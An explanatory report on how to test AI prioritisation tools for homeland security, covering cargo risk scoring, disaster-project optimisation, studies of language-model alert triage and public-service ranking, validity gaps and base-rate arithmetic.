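# Testing AI decision-support tools in homeland security work: from benchmark results to agency use

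## AI-generated priorities in homeland security and the ways to test them

Homeland security agencies do not have enough inspectors, patrols or grant money to cover all the cargo, travellers, vessels, flood defences and computer networks they are responsible for. They have to decide what comes first, and software now does part of the sorting. A decision-support tool is software that advises a person who keeps the formal power to decide. AI-generated priorities are rankings, scores or schedules, made by an AI tool, that put some cases, places or projects ahead of others for attention or resources.

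U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that runs the country's ports of entry, has long used a typical system of this kind, the Automated Targeting System. CBP's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), described it as a "decision support tool" in *Automated Targeting System*, a 2017 privacy assessment. The system compares records about travellers, cargo and vehicles with law enforcement and intelligence data. For cargo, it produces a risk score. An officer then decides whether to hold the shipment, and other officers scan it or open it. People act at several points between the score and the search, so an accurate score does not guarantee better security, and a test has to measure how much of that accuracy remains by the time of the search.

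### How agencies rank risks without AI

Agencies ranked risks long before they had machine learning, and a new tool has to beat those older methods. *Supply Chain Security* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, describes one of them. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) wrote rules for maritime cargo and gave each rule a weight. Some rules checked whether a party to the shipment matched a known terrorist or past offender, and others checked for missing data, such as an importer's address. CBP added up the weights of the rules a shipment triggered and used the total to classify it as low, medium or high risk.

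CBP policy required officers to review every medium-risk and high-risk shipment, and to hold the high-risk ones unless further research removed the concern. Officers at the six port units that GAO visited treated the risk score as a starting point, then searched the web, business records and visa data. They could pick out a low-risk shipment on a hunch based on recent seizures, or pass a medium-risk one because a clerical error had raised its score. CBP scanned some containers regardless of their score, for example every seventh one off a ship. In fiscal year 2011 it scanned 4.13% of maritime containers.

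CBP's figures for the year to spring 2012 give some idea of how well the rules worked. The rules had given a high-risk score to 6.3% of the shipments in which officers found a potential threat, and to 3.6% of the examined shipments in which they found none. High scores were therefore less than twice as common among the shipments with a potential threat. The other 93.7% of those shipments had low or medium scores, so officers had examined them for some other reason.

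In these figures, "threat" is a proxy measure. CBP had never found a true terrorist threat in a container, so it counted finds that resembled a possible terrorist shipment. The figures are old and show little about CBP's accuracy today, but the measurement problem remains.

GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) describes the more recent screening sequence. A ship's owner or agent notifies the Coast Guard at least 96 hours before arrival, and cargo data reach CBP 24 hours before loading at the foreign port. Staff at a national targeting centre and at the ports choose shipments for examination. Officers X-ray those shipments and may have a container unpacked if the image looks wrong. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) explains that companies that join a CBP security partnership get fewer inspections in return for meeting extra requirements. CBP aims to inspect all cargo that it designates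 high-risk, but GAO found that the agency had not clearly defined that target.

GAO's 2025 audit also found that DHS had not fully assessed whether this layered approach works. This makes it harder to test an AI tool against the approach, because the baseline, meaning the results the agency gets without the tool, is partly unmeasured.

Emergency planners rank priorities differently. Under a Federal Emergency Management Agency process called the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment, state officials list the hazards they face and estimate the near-worst-case harm from each. Planners then judge which projects deserve money, as in Iowa, where projects receive letter grades from A to D. RAND's *Institutional Risk Analysis Maturity at the U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2025) compared the department's risk analysis with that of four federal bodies, including the nuclear and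 aviation regulators, and looked for ways the department could improve its own. The four bodies had developed their risk analysis over about 50 years.

### Three kinds of tool

A scoring tool gives each case a number or a band, and staff review the highest-ranked cases first. Cargo targeting is the clearest current use. In *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*, testimony to Congress on behalf of CBP, Sabatino (2026) described how the agency combines the Automated Targeting System with shipping data and intelligence to pick high-risk shipments before they arrive. CBP also plans to use AI to reduce the manual reading of scan images. Slides on CBP's work from a 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) customs meeting list predicting smuggling attempts and using AI to assess shipment risk among the agency's applications.

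In February 2019, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a "Hurricane Score" to rate people with pending immigration cases from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. ICE has since retired the score, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). After Hurricane Ian in 2022, FEMA used a machine-learning application to assess damage to buildings, the trade outlet ExecutiveGov reported. Such damage ratings can be used to set priorities, though they are not priorities themselves.

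In the HSToday opinion column *Why Explainable AI Is Not Enough for Homeland Security Operations*, Mark Bailey, a former National Intelligence University professor, argues that "risk score: 0.87" may be enough for triage, but a supervisor or inspector general also needs to know what changed, when it changed and which sources contributed. Bailey does not test this claim, but it gives testers a reason to record exactly what the officer saw on the screen.

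An optimiser takes a list of options, with their costs and expected benefits, and finds the combination with the greatest expected benefit within a budget. The options might be patrol routes or projects that reduce disaster risk. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (Akbari and MacKenzie, 2025) presents a model for choosing among 52 such projects in Iowa. It covers 16 hazards, including floods, tornadoes, cyberattacks and a pandemic, and six kinds of harm, from deaths to power cuts. The intended user is a planner at the state's homeland security department.

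The model puts a dollar value on each kind of harm and calculates the expected loss from each hazard as

probability × total harm in dollars

Each project that applies to a hazard multiplies its probability, its harm or both by a factor between 0 and 1. The optimiser searches for the set of projects that leaves the smallest total loss across all 16 hazards within the budget. With no projects, the expected loss is $7.62 billion. Spending the first $1 million lowers it to about $5.0 billion, and funding every project, at a cost of $120 million, lowers it only to $4.46 billion.

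The model selects a package of projects for a given budget, and these are not necessarily the top projects in a ranking. At a budget of $600,000, it selects four projects, including a cheap one that helps communities join a flood-insurance rating scheme. At $700,000, it drops that project and adds two better ones.

Akbari and MacKenzie tested the model on public records and estimates. They based some of the probabilities on storm data since 1980. For example, nine severe winter storms in 44 years give an annual chance of about 20%. Other inputs came from dam records, federal cost databases, the state's own hazard assessment, journal articles and news stories. The weakest inputs are the estimates of how much good each project does, which come from converting the state's letter grades into numbers. Akbari and MacKenzie say they chose the conversion arbitrarily. An A grade normally stands for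 a 10% cut in a hazard's probability, a 20% cut in some or all kinds of harm, or both, depending on what they judged the project to affect. For the four projects that cover all 16 hazards, they halved the cut in harm.

The grades have a large effect on the model's savings estimates. In the model, floods cost Iowa an expected $212 million a year. One A-grade project spends $80,000 on technical advice to 15 communities about their flood problems. If it lowers both the chance of a flood and every kind of flood damage, the model uses its grade, not measured results, to estimate that it saves about $59 million a year.

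Three other conversions of the grades gave largely the same projects, which suggests that the selection is stable as long as the grades are right. With the pandemic removed, the model's total loss ($903 million) is close to the $842 million in a federal index of natural-hazard losses, which supports the risk estimates. Neither check shows whether the chosen projects would reduce losses in Iowa, and the study did not test the model's advice with the department's staff.

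The third kind of tool is a language model that drafts a ranked plan. Given a request and documents such as this week's cargo notices, intelligence bulletins and staff rosters, it would list what to inspect first and explain why. A supervisor would edit or approve the draft. Such a draft is harder to check than a score because its ranking, facts and reasoning may each be wrong.

Two DHS tools handle text in a similar way but, as publicly described, do not rank it. The Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) Answer Engine answers frontline staff's questions about policies and procedures, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement adopts AI with caution amid growing capabilities*. It went live in June 2026, and DHS now lists it as high-impact AI, the class of federal uses that must meet extra safeguards. FedScoop reported that ICE's ELITE tool uses generative AI to extract information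 from warrants and criminal records for officers.

### From a score to a security result

An invented agency makes the steps easier to follow. Each week it receives 10,000 cargo notices, has the staff for 200 inspections, and faces about 10 shipments that hide a threat. The base rate, the share of all cases that are true threats, is 0.1%. Inspectors who chose 200 shipments at random would find one threat every five weeks on average. A perfect ranking would find all 10 every week, and 190 of the 200 inspections would still turn up nothing. (A real agency would not know that there were 10. The example assumes it so that the sums can be done.)

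Now give this agency a scoring tool. The chain has five links:

1. **Score.** The model assigns a number to each notice. Suppose that six of the 10 threats land among the 200 highest numbers.
2. **Output.** The screen shows officers those 200, perhaps with reasons, perhaps only with a colour.
3. **Decision.** Officers swap some of the 200 for choices of their own and, as it happens, drop one of the six threats. Five remain.
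4. **Action.** Inspectors scan and search the shipments. They miss one threat and find four.
5. **Security result.** Fewer threats reach their targets, unless the smugglers simply switch to another port.

Suppose a tool catches six threats on paper but leads to only four finds in use. If officers would have found three without it, the tool has added one. Experienced officers may also raise the total by finding threats that the model ranked low. A panellist on HSDF The Podcast said that at CBP, AI flags what looks odd, and officers and specialists then work out whether it is a real concern. How well they do that depends on both the staff and the tool, and no benchmark score measures it.

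### What each kind of test observes

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers that testers use to score AI systems. For the cargo agency, it might be 5,000 old notices for cargo whose contents inspectors identified at the time. Those contents are the ground truth, which is the outcome accepted as correct and established independently of the tool. The Iowa exercise is not a benchmark because there is no agreed answer about which projects were the right ones.

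In a controlled study, researchers set the task, the data and the conditions, usually away from live work. They might ask 40 officers to rank the same 100 notices, half of them with the tool and half without.

In an observational study, researchers examine what happened in real use without assigning who used the tool. If the ports that adopted it seize more than other ports, the tool may be the cause, or those ports may always have seized more.

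In silent running, the tool processes live data and the agency records its output without showing it to the officers making the decisions. The agency can then compare the tool's recommendations with what the officers chose.

In a staged exercise, an agency simulates an incident or threat, and its staff respond as they would to a real one. The cargo agency, for example, could hide dummy weapons in a few shipments and see whether staff open those shipments.

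In a field trial, the agency tests the tool in live work. It plans which weeks or ports get the ranked list, choosing them at random where possible, and compares their results with those of the weeks or ports that work without it.

| Test | Score and output | Decision | Action | Security result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Yes, on fixed items | No | No | No |
| Controlled study | Yes | Yes, on a set task | Rarely | No |
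| Observational study | If the agency kept logs | Yes | Yes | In part, without an assigned comparison |
| Silent running | Yes, on live data | Only decisions made without the tool | Only actions taken without the tool | No effect to observe |
| Staged exercise | Yes | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Simulated only |
| Field trial | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part, often through a proxy measure |

Auditors already ask for evidence that airport machines work in practice. GAO has told TSA to analyse more rigorously whether certain explosives detectors work in real-world settings before it qualifies them for commercial use, according to FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs*.

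The last column stays weak even for a field trial. Sabatino told Congress that in fiscal year 2025 CBP's large scanners examined more than 17 million containers, rail cars and vehicles, and that the scans led to the seizure of 110,000 pounds of narcotics. These figures can't be used to work out how much got past the scanners. Random inspections could, in principle, provide an estimate, but at the cargo agency's base rate, inspectors would need to do 1,000 of them to expect to find a single threat, which would take the whole inspection staff five weeks.

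## What controlled studies of AI prioritising have measured

Researchers can work around the shortage of known threats by testing AI tools on cases whose answers they already know. In most of the studies described here, no officer or planner saw the tool's output, so the studies measured only the output, not its effect on decisions. The closest match to homeland security work comes from computer security, where analysts, like cargo officers, get far more warnings than they can investigate.

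### Sorting security alerts

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for intrusions. Detection software raises alerts, and a first-line analyst either closes each one or passes it on for investigation. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the research institute Ai2 on this task. They built a network of six virtual machines, attacked it with standard tools, and kept 178 alerts, 104 from attacks and 74 from harmless activity. For each alert, a model had to decide whether it came from a real attack and choose a priority: low, medium, high or critical.

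Most of the language models caught the attacks but raised many false alarms. GPT-4o caught 98 of the 104 attacks but also flagged 52 of the 74 harmless alerts. GPT-4.5 Preview had the best balance among the language models, catching 97 attacks and raising 25 false alarms. A linear support vector machine, a much simpler statistical classifier, performed better overall. It caught slightly fewer attacks (89%) but raised only about 10 false alarms. However, it had the advantage of training on labelled alerts from the same laboratory, while the language models had only a short instruction.

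The models did much worse on priorities. They chose the right level for 19% to 50% of the alerts, while labelling every alert "low" would have been right for 76%. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, though, because labelling every alert "low" would also have missed all 30 of the high and critical alerts. Olmo 3, Ai2's model, put all 30 in the top two levels, but it put 153 of the 178 alerts there. GPT-4.1 put fewer alerts in those levels and missed 16 of the 30.

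These numbers measure how closely the models matched the severity levels that the detection software attaches to its own rules. Rieger and colleagues treated those levels as the correct priorities and hid them from the models. The software's levels made 136 alerts low priority, although only 74 alerts were harmless. At least 62 alerts from attacks therefore counted as low priority, and a model lost marks if it rated one of them "high". The models could not reproduce the software's levels in this study, but it is unknown whether an experienced analyst would have agreed with the software's ratings or the models'.

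The models also saw each alert in isolation, while a real analyst would search the logs for related activity. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that allows such searches. They replayed four days of recorded network activity through a working monitoring system, and a language model investigated 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. They tried five common ways of organising the model's work, and the best one missed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

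Part of the explanation is in the investigation logs. When a model's searches found nothing, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if finding nothing proved them harmless. Asking the model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a sixth design, AIDA, which splits the work between several agents. One proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third decides between them, requiring stronger evidence for closing an alert than for passing it on. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs.

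That is a big improvement, but the sample makes it hard to interpret. The researchers designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts. Also, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for web-server errors, which produced no harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that passed on everything from those two rules and closed the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have known to write that filter in advance, but its success shows how little the attacks varied. Only two alerts came from the stage at which the intruder gained administrator rights.

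Newer models would probably improve on some of Rieger and colleagues' results. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4.5 Preview by July 2025, and newer models have replaced the rest. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compared an old model with more recent ones on 100 alerts, half of them real attacks. GPT-4o mini, which Rieger and colleagues also tested, classified 75 correctly, compared with 96 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98 for GPT-5. But this task was easier, because the models only had to separate attacks from false alarms, not assign priority levels, and they received a recording of the relevant network traffic instead of having to find it. Results also depend on how the work is organised. With AIDA, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B did almost as well as the study's main model.

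### Planning a response, and knowing when to hold back

After a break-in to a computer network, staff have to choose what to do and in what order. They might disconnect an infected server, save the evidence, remove the intruder and then restore service. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, built a system that proposes these actions one at a time and abstains when its forecasts conflict.

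At each step, a language model suggests three candidate actions and predicts how much longer the recovery would take after each. The system turns the spread of the predictions into a consistency score between 0 and 1:

consistency = exp(−0.9 × V)

V is the variance of the three predictions, the average squared distance from their mean. If the score is above 0.9, the system picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it abstains, collects feedback on the action it would have picked, and generates new candidate actions. The feedback can come from a simulated copy of the network or from an expert.

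If the three predictions are all 5, V is 0 and the score is 1, so the system goes ahead. If they are 5, 5 and 6, V is 0.22 and the score falls to 0.82, so the system abstains. The test is strict, but it measures only whether the forecasts agree, so three bad actions with equally optimistic forecasts would pass.

Hammar and colleagues chose the 0.9 threshold using 100 sets of candidates in which the system's preferred action was known to be useless. They proved that at most 5% of such sets would pass the threshold, provided new cases come from the same distribution as those 100. That condition might not hold if an attacker used a new method.

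The researchers tested the system on 25 incidents from four public datasets. It needed an average of 12.02 actions to complete a recovery, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger models. The researchers call this measure "recovery time", but it counts actions regardless of how long each one takes. The datasets contained no response plans, so the researchers wrote the reference plans themselves.

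The experiment supports abstaining, because the share of useless actions rose from 2% to 6% when the researchers switched that step off. When they removed the forecasts and the feedback, the average plan grew to 21 actions, longer than Gemini's. An agency would have to supply that feedback, and about half of the system's requests for it were unnecessary. No security team carried out any of the plans. Newer models have since replaced the three larger ones, Gemini, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

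### Two tests from public services

The next two studies are about public health and housing, not homeland security. They are useful here because they involve the same kind of task, in which an agency has more cases than it can serve and must use several signs of risk to decide which come first.

In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) asked AI models to distribute 1,000 childhood lead-testing kits in each of Chicago, New York and Washington, which had 136 neighbourhoods in total. The researchers tested GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 in two modes each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in one. Most modes let the model search the web for many minutes before answering. The prompt named the factors to consider, including the number of untested children, past lead levels and the share of residents with public health insurance.

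The researchers then checked whether each model's top three neighbourhoods in each of three cities matched their own, for a maximum of nine matches. GPT-5 in its "deep research" mode did best with six, and Gemini got two. On average, the models matched 46% of the researchers' picks. That is far better than random, but a planner who followed the advice would have ranked several high-risk areas too low. No model put West Englewood, one of Chicago's worst-affected areas, in its top three.

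The reference answer came from the researchers' own Priority Score, a weighted sum of lead levels, untested children and public insurance coverage. The prompt did not give the weights, so a model could read the right data and still be marked wrong for weighing them differently. The weights also differ within the paper. If insurance coverage has a correlation of 0.6 with lead levels, its weight is 0.3 in the text but 0.6 in the printed algorithm. The measure also gives the same penalty for picking the fourth-ranked neighbourhood as for picking the last, and it ignores how many kits each neighbourhood receives.

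But some of the mistakes do not depend on the formula. In Washington, the postal area 20011 had almost twice the lead rate of the next highest area, yet two of the five configurations left it out of their top three. Afane and colleagues found that the models often cited old figures when newer ones were available, and relied on articles that described a neighbourhood as vulnerable without giving data. The researchers did not ask health officials to do the same task, so the study can't show whether the models were worse than the people they might advise. All three companies have since released newer models.

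In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used real records from homelessness services in St. Louis, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To keep the records private, they ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on their own computers. Both models are now well out of date. The researchers had a model compare two households at a time and decide which should get the more intensive help. They did this for about 40% of the possible pairs and combined the answers into a full ranking.

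The study compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The models' rankings had correlations between −0.20 and 0.22 with the official vulnerability scores used in the city. Either the models had learned almost nothing about the official criteria for who was most vulnerable, or they were applying different ones.

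### Whether the same cases get the same ranking twice

Pokharel and colleagues also ran each model twice on the same records. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, when it should have been close to 1. The random choice of pairs may explain some of the difference, but the answers that most influenced the rankings also changed, with little overlap between runs. In some cases, the same answer raised a household's priority in one run and lowered it in the other.

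An unstable ranking would be a serious problem for the invented cargo agency, which inspects 200 of its 10,000 shipments a week. If its tool ranked the same week's notices twice with a correlation of 0.25 between the runs, and the scores followed a bell-shaped distribution, the two lists of 200 would have only about 14 shipments in common. Whether inspectors opened a particular container would depend mostly on which run the supervisor used. Testers should therefore compare the top of the list across runs as well as the whole ranking, because the agency inspects only the shipments at the top.

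Larger models may answer more consistently. Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten pairs of households from an earlier experiment and repeated each question ten times. The models mostly made the same choice each time they saw a given pair, but ten pairs are too few to show that they would rank hundreds of households consistently. Newer versions do not always do better. In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Mesut Cicek, an associate professor, described repeatedly asking ChatGPT whether research supported a hypothesis and getting different answers. Its accuracy was about the same in 2025, with ChatGPT-5 mini, as in 2024, with ChatGPT-3.5.

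In the small test of household pairs, the models also differed on policy. When the models were given only the predicted risk of a return to homelessness, GPT-3.5 nearly always gave the better housing to the household at higher risk, while the others favoured the household at lower risk. Both policies are defensible, since the first helps the people in most danger and the second helps those more likely to stay housed. A security agency has a similar choice between sending patrols where the threat is greatest and sending them where they would reduce it most. If it doesn't choose deliberately, it may do so by accident when it picks a model.

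Consistent rankings can also be wrong, since even a bad fixed formula gives the same ranking every time. Rieger and colleagues ran each model only once on their alerts, so their study can't distinguish a consistent tendency to exaggerate threats from chance variation.

### What agreement with experts can show

The researchers in the alert studies had ground truth about which activity was hostile, because they had launched the attacks or had records of them. But the studies' priority labels were based only on someone's judgement, whether a software maker's severity levels, the researchers' formula or an official questionnaire.

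Measuring a tool's agreement with expert judgement is still useful. If its list looks nothing like the one experienced staff would draw up, someone should find out why before using it. But agreement scores can't show that a tool is better than the experts, because it loses marks wherever it improves on their judgement and gains marks for copying their mistakes.

Experts may also disagree with one another, or with their own agency's rules. Pokharel and colleagues checked how well each ranking predicted which households caseworkers had given intensive help. They calculated how often each ranking placed a household that got this help above one that did not. Random ranking would do so 50% of the time. For single adults, the figure was 69% for the main official score and between 51% and 62% for the models. For families and young people, the official scores and the models all fell between 51% and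 57%. So a model that agreed perfectly with the official scores would still have disagreed with the caseworkers much of the time. The study did not follow the households to see whose choices worked out better.

An early study from Italy shows that results can look good when a model's answers are compared with past expert conclusions. Esposito and Palagiano (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Preliminary Security Risk Analysis*, took short extracts from more than 50 risk analyses at a company in the civil and military security sector. The task was to answer "yes" if an extract described a security risk, "no" if it did not, and "more" if there was too little information. They trained GPT-3.5 on some of the extracts and tested it on 40 others (41 in parts of the paper). Seven experts answered the same questions.

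GPT-3.5 with extra training was right 90% of the time and took 18 seconds. Without that training, it scored 52.5%. Six of the seven experts scored between 60% and 80%. The seventh, a security director with 45 years' experience, got everything right in just under 13 minutes.

The result is mainly of historical interest now, because GPT-3.5 is long out of date and 40 extracts are a small sample. The company's risk team and the researchers had agreed on the right answers, so the score measured how closely the model matched that team's judgement, not whether the risks were real or whether using the model would have made the company safer. The model also did not have to rank the risks, so the test did not show whether it could help a manager decide which to deal with first.

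### Rating the text instead of the ranking

When there is no agreed answer, an evaluator can rate the quality of the tool's report. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) turns the United States intelligence community's standards for good analysis into a nine-item checklist for AI systems. The evaluator checks, for example, whether the system describes its sources, expresses uncertainty, considers alternatives and argues logically. One of the three researchers worked at DHS.

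Arizona State University's *Enhancing AI for Homeland Security* describes a project that uses this scorecard to rate ChatGPT's work on intelligence tasks such as summarising text, picking out key details and building timelines. The project also looks at whether a few worked examples in the prompt improve the answers. The description gives no results.

An earlier experiment gives better evidence of whether highly rated tools improve decisions. For *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023), Salehi, Ba and colleagues built two tools, each in two versions, one designed to score well on the checklist and the other to score badly. The first tool, tested with 146 airport screening officers, compared two photographs and advised whether they showed the same person. Officers who used the version designed to score well rated it higher on all nine items and, on one of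 two questionnaires, trusted it more. They also took longer over each decision, 13.3 seconds against 11.3. They were right 77% of the time, against 75% for the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Both versions used the same face-matching algorithm but differed in the information shown with its advice, such as a confidence level and a page of details. The officers still rated the version with more information as more accurate.

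The second tool summarised documents for 23 DHS intelligence analysts, who had to work out the cause of a fictional terrorist threat. As with the first tool, the richer version got better ratings but did not lead to better work. Its users' reports scored slightly lower on average, though with so few analysts the difference could be due to chance.

The scorecard can still reveal faults, such as missing sources or a claim made with too much confidence, but it does not test whether the case at the top of a list belongs there. Afane and colleagues similarly observed that the models' reports on lead testing often looked detailed and well supported while recommending that kits go to the wrong neighbourhoods. A tester who reads only the report could rate such advice highly.

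### Experiments with people in them

A few studies measure how people perform with an AI tool. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a randomised trial by Microsoft with 149 novice security analysts. Those who used its Security Copilot assistant were 7% more accurate and about 26% faster. Microsoft was testing its own product, the participants knew whether they had the assistant, and the trial dates from 2023, when the assistant ran on GPT-4.

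The survey also covers an observational study of 45 working analysts, who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. They most often wanted help understanding a command (31%) or writing and editing text (22%). Neither task involves deciding which alert to handle first, so even heavy use of a chatbot in a security team may be little evidence of how well the chatbot sets priorities.

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experiments on teams of people and AI, published before April 2025. In 34 of them, one person worked with one AI. Games were the most common subject, and 17 experiments took place inside commercial games such as *Rocket League*. Five were about security and five about disaster response. In one of the disaster experiments, three-member teams of people and AI sent out relief resources in a simulated city, a task close to an agency's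 problem.

Someone playing a game with an AI usually sees the result within minutes and can adjust. In cargo screening, a targeting officer, a port officer and a scanner crew may all handle the same shipment, and if they let a threat through, they may never find out.

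## Why those results may not hold in agency work

External validity is the extent to which a study's result holds for other people, places, times and conditions. A tool can legitimately earn a high test score and still lose much of its accuracy at a port, for reasons ranging from blank fields in a cargo notice to smugglers changing their habits. A stronger model will probably fix some of these problems, but it will make little difference to others and may make one or two worse.

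### A test task unlike the real one

Testers simplify a task so that they can mark the answers, and the simplification can change the result. In medicine, for example, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that OpenAI's health chatbot underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. The researchers gave the chatbot 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. It had to answer with one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to an emergency department now), and could not ask the patient anything.

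In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried other formats on general-purpose models. In one asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 chose the right letter in 4 of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. With the same change, Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A tester who accepted only letters would have concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro could not recognise the emergency.

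That suggests the exam format hides what models can do, but the researchers' second experiment suggested otherwise. They ran the 60 original cases through six models. Free-text answers to messages written as a patient would write them scored 78.7%, slightly below the 81.8% for the original format. On the four cases behind the 52% figure, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of answers in the original format and 50% in free text. In each of those free-text "errors", the model advised getting care the same day, which the graders filed under C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) instead of D. Much of the score therefore depended on how the graders converted written advice into a letter. An agency would have the same difficulty with a language model that drafts inspection plans, because someone would have to decide whether "look at this one early if a scanner is free" counts as high priority.

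Many benchmarks also leave out the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Three language models tested alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than a control group who mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew.

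Standard tests would not have predicted this. A model could score above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the human users with a language model playing the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but how well they did on a scenario did not predict how well real people did on it. An agency that tests a tool on simulated officers could likewise misjudge how well real officers would do with it.

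Performance can also drop sharply between tasks that look alike. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which consultants with an AI assistant completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without one. On a task just outside the AI's abilities, however, they were correct 19 percentage points less often. Newer models can do many tasks that the 2023 assistant could not, but an agency still has to find out whether its task is one of them. A stronger model also doesn't settle how to mark a free-text plan. Bean and colleagues used models from 2024 and thought it unclear whether better ones would help real users or only widen the gap.

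### Missing, late and restricted data

A benchmark item arrives complete, but a live cargo notice may lack an importer's address, and a correction may arrive after the tool has ranked the week's shipments. Mark Bailey's HSToday column lists other ways data can fail: a sensor breaks, a reporting channel stops sending reports, or nobody ever watched an area closely. Unless the records mark the difference, a tool can't distinguish an area with little activity from one that nobody observed, and it will rank both low.

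The medical trial, unlike Bailey, gives measurements. In conversation with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, far fewer than when they were given the whole scenario. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message left out facts the model needed. Only seven of those users supplied more later.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for a difference between test cases and real consultations. Whoever writes a test case has already decided which facts matter, while in a real consultation somebody has to draw them out. The paper cites a 1975 study in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient, before any examination. A targeting officer who phones a shipper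 about an odd weight is doing similar work. A scoring tool that reads cargo data directly does not depend on what an officer types, but it still depends on what the shipper chose to declare.

Even complete data may not represent the places or cases an agency deals with. In a commentary in CTC Sentinel (2025), Nicholas Clark, a statistician and former Army intelligence officer, described a model that located buildings and road junctions in satellite images. It performed "horribly" in North Africa when it relied on data from Europe, though Clark gave no figures. Cargo records have a similar weakness because they show the true contents of only those shipments that someone chose to open.

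Secrecy also restricts the data a tool can use. Caballero and Jenkins (2024), in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, describe "classification by combination", in which separate unclassified facts become classified when combined. A tool that merges port schedules, staff rosters and intelligence bulletins could create classified information this way. When they wrote, the Navy advised against using commercial language models for operational work and the Space Force had temporarily banned them. Those policies date from 2023 and 2024 and may have changed, but an agency may still have to run a different model from the one a vendor tested, or withhold its most useful data from the tool.

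A stronger model can infer more from partial evidence and may detect that something is missing, but it can't recover a fact that was never in its input. Clark warns that an advanced algorithm working on messy data may only add "a false level of certainty".

### A different base rate

The mix of cases in agency work will differ from the mix in the test, even if the task and the data match. Suppose a vendor tests a tool for the cargo agency on 1,000 old notices, half of them threats. The tool catches 90% of the threats (450) and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless notices (25), so about 95% of its 475 flags are right.

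In live work, the agency receives 10,000 notices a week, and 10 of them hide threats. The tool still catches 90% of the threats, which is nine. It also still flags 5% of the harmless notices, but there are now 9,990 of those, so it raises about 500 false alarms. Of roughly 509 flags, nine are right, or 1.8%. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

where c is the share of threats caught, f is the share of harmless cases flagged and b is the base rate. The tool's two error rates have not changed at all. Only b has, from 50% to 0.1%.

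The agency can inspect 200 shipments. If staff draw them at random from the 509 flags, they will find about 3.5 threats a week on average. Random inspection of all cargo would find 0.2, so the tool multiplies the yield by almost 18. That is a real benefit, though nothing like what "95% right" would lead a manager to expect. It is also a small gain if officers already find three threats by their own methods. (If the tool gives scores and not just flags, staff should do better by starting at the top.)

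The same arithmetic shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Threats caught | Harmless cases flagged | Flags a week | Threats among the flags | Threats found in 200 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 509 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 5% | 510 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 1% | 109 | 9 | 9 |

Perfect detection would increase the number of threats found by less than half a threat a week. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would lead to more than five extra finds a week, because inspectors could then open every flagged shipment. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every threat in the shipments they open.

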